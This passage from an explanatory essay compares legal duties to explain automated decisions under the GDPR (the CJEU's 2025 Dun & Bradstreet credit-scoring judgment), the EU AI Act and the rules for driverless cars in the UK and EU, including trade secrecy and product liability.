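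Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that its vehicles continue to meet the legal test for self-driving, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* explains. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the government false or misleading information about safety. Trials by Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were due to reach London's roads in 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

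A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than an average driver, but nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. A British regulator will probably need something like Waymo's model of an attentive driver, and the result will depend on how the modelled driver reacts.

The phrase has a practical advantage because courts can judge driving without finding out what the driver was thinking. British law already treats drivers as careless if their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a court can apply this test to a video of one manoeuvre. The surgeons who judged whether a robot had put a clip in the right place could work from a video in the same way. A court can therefore judge an opaque car as it would a person, at least for single acts that a camera has recorded.

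### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Austrian customer, called CK in the judgment, wanted a contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because, according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, she couldn't reliably pay.

She complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even when another company turned the customer away.

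Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. This explanation was probably also unfaithful, because the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit, yet she was unable to pay according to the assessment the phone company used.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided she had been told enough. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the agency should give her the data it had used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

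### Why the formula would not do

In February 2025, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and a company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

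The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court reasoned that they can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision, so an explanation that only a mathematician can follow is useless to most of them.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose, to take an invented formula, that an agency calculates

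score = 35 + 5 × (years at current address) − 10 × (unpaid bills)

and accepts anyone with at least 50 points. A woman with no unpaid bills who has lived at her address for one year scores 40. The agency can tell her that she would have passed with three years at the same address. If she has in fact lived there for four, she knows immediately what to contest.

Real scores may depend on hundreds of facts, but an agency can produce the same kind of answer for an opaque network. It changes "one year" to "three years", leaves everything else alone and runs the network again. This is the same kind of test as darkening the strip of asphalt. The answer comes from the system that made the decision, whereas LIME would have fitted a simple formula to Steve's loan application.

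Naming one change that would have reversed the refusal is still only part of an explanation, because several changes might have done so and the agency could choose the least embarrassing one to disclose. If a different postcode would also have got the woman her contract, the agency might prefer to cite her years at the address. The judgment limits this by requiring that she be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used. But she might learn that her postcode counted without learning how much.

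CK also may not be able to check the answer herself. This is why the expert wanted her to have other people's scores, and the Vienna court feared that companies could otherwise give false information. Under the judgment, a regulator or a court can examine the protected material, but a customer who doesn't complain has to trust the company's answer.

### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from telling the customer more. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests in each case and decide how much the customer may see. That decision should not leave the customer with no information. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. *Automated credit assessment*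 (2025), the Court's official summary, confirms that EU law rules out such a general exclusion.

The rules for driverless cars treat secrets in a similar way. A maker can keep its most sensitive safety analysis at its own offices, but inspectors may read it there, and the company must preserve it for ten years after it stops building the vehicle. In both cases, a public body can see more than competitors or customers. However, CK can ask to receive part of the information, while the regulation on driverless cars gives a pedestrian no such right.

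### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two further duties to explain, both for "high-risk" systems. These include software for scoring people's credit, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits.

Article 13 concerns the organisations that use these systems, such as a bank that buys scoring software. They must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions in which it may fail and, where relevant, features that help to explain its output. The article doesn't prohibit opaque models. A bank might interpret a score of 40 correctly if it knows how many people with that score fail to pay, even if nobody can say how the network arrived at it.

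Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation if she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then tell her what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This covers cases that the GDPR may miss, such as when a bank clerk looks at a score and then makes the decision herself. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. She would also need the GDPR if her score came from a simple points table that people had written by hand, because the Act may not count that as AI.

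| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Instructions for interpreting and using the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by certain high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
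| Regulation 2022/1426 | The approval authority | The design, the safety argument, test results and reports |

Driverless cars fall almost entirely outside these duties. The Act leaves vehicles to existing laws on vehicle approval, and Article 86 doesn't cover them. Article 86 also excludes AI that helps manage road traffic, although the Act treats that as high-risk.

The Act does affect driverless cars indirectly. When the Commission writes new rules for AI that performs safety functions in vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. A future version of the driving regulation might therefore require that a fleet operator can interpret what its cars report. The Commission doesn't mention the Act in its stated reasons for the March 2026 amendment.

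Most of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so lawyers may disagree about when people can first rely on it.

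### Reasons for a refusal, tests for the brakes

A person can demand reasons for being refused a €10 phone contract but not for being hit by a driverless car. This difference may seem odd, but one justification is that a refusal can be reversed. If CK learns that the agency had the wrong address, she can correct it and get her contract, whereas nobody can contest a braking manoeuvre in time to change it.

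The two cases also differ in how much time they allow. The cyclist and the car, closing at 30 km/h, have about a second. Under the GDPR, a company has a month to answer a request, and a customer can usually wait that long for a phone.

A less obvious reason is that tests work much better for braking than for credit. An examiner can put a dummy in front of a car and see whether it stops, but a lender finds out only whether the people it accepted pay their bills. Suppose an agency approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 776 of them pay. Its 97% record looks excellent, but it would be the same even if all 200 people it refused would have paid too. Since the record doesn't show wrongful refusals, an explanation may be the only way for a refused applicant to discover one. This is close to Robbins's distinction between outputs people can check and outputs they can't.

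These arguments justify testing a car instead of requiring it to explain its actions while driving. They are much weaker after a collision, when the injured person has a compensation claim to pursue and as much time to study an explanation as CK had.

Liability law reduces the need for an explanation. In Britain, the insurer must compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to show why the car failed to brake. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, also covers software. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This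 makes opacity a risk for the company and gives it a financial reason to keep better records than the driving regulation requires.

Compensation doesn't prevent the next collision. To prevent it, an engineer needs to know what the car detected and what it expected to happen. A car has too little time to react for the law to make it explain itself before it brakes, but that doesn't justify letting its recorder omit how it classified the person it hit. The EU could add those classifications to the list of data that recorders must store, for cars that produce them, and require makers of end-to-end models to keep enough raw data for a replay.

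A driverless taxi company can also make decisions that resemble a credit refusal. If its software wrongly identifies a passenger as someone who damaged a seat and bans her, she needs to know what the company thinks she did, which a braking test can't show. The GDPR may entitle her to an explanation.
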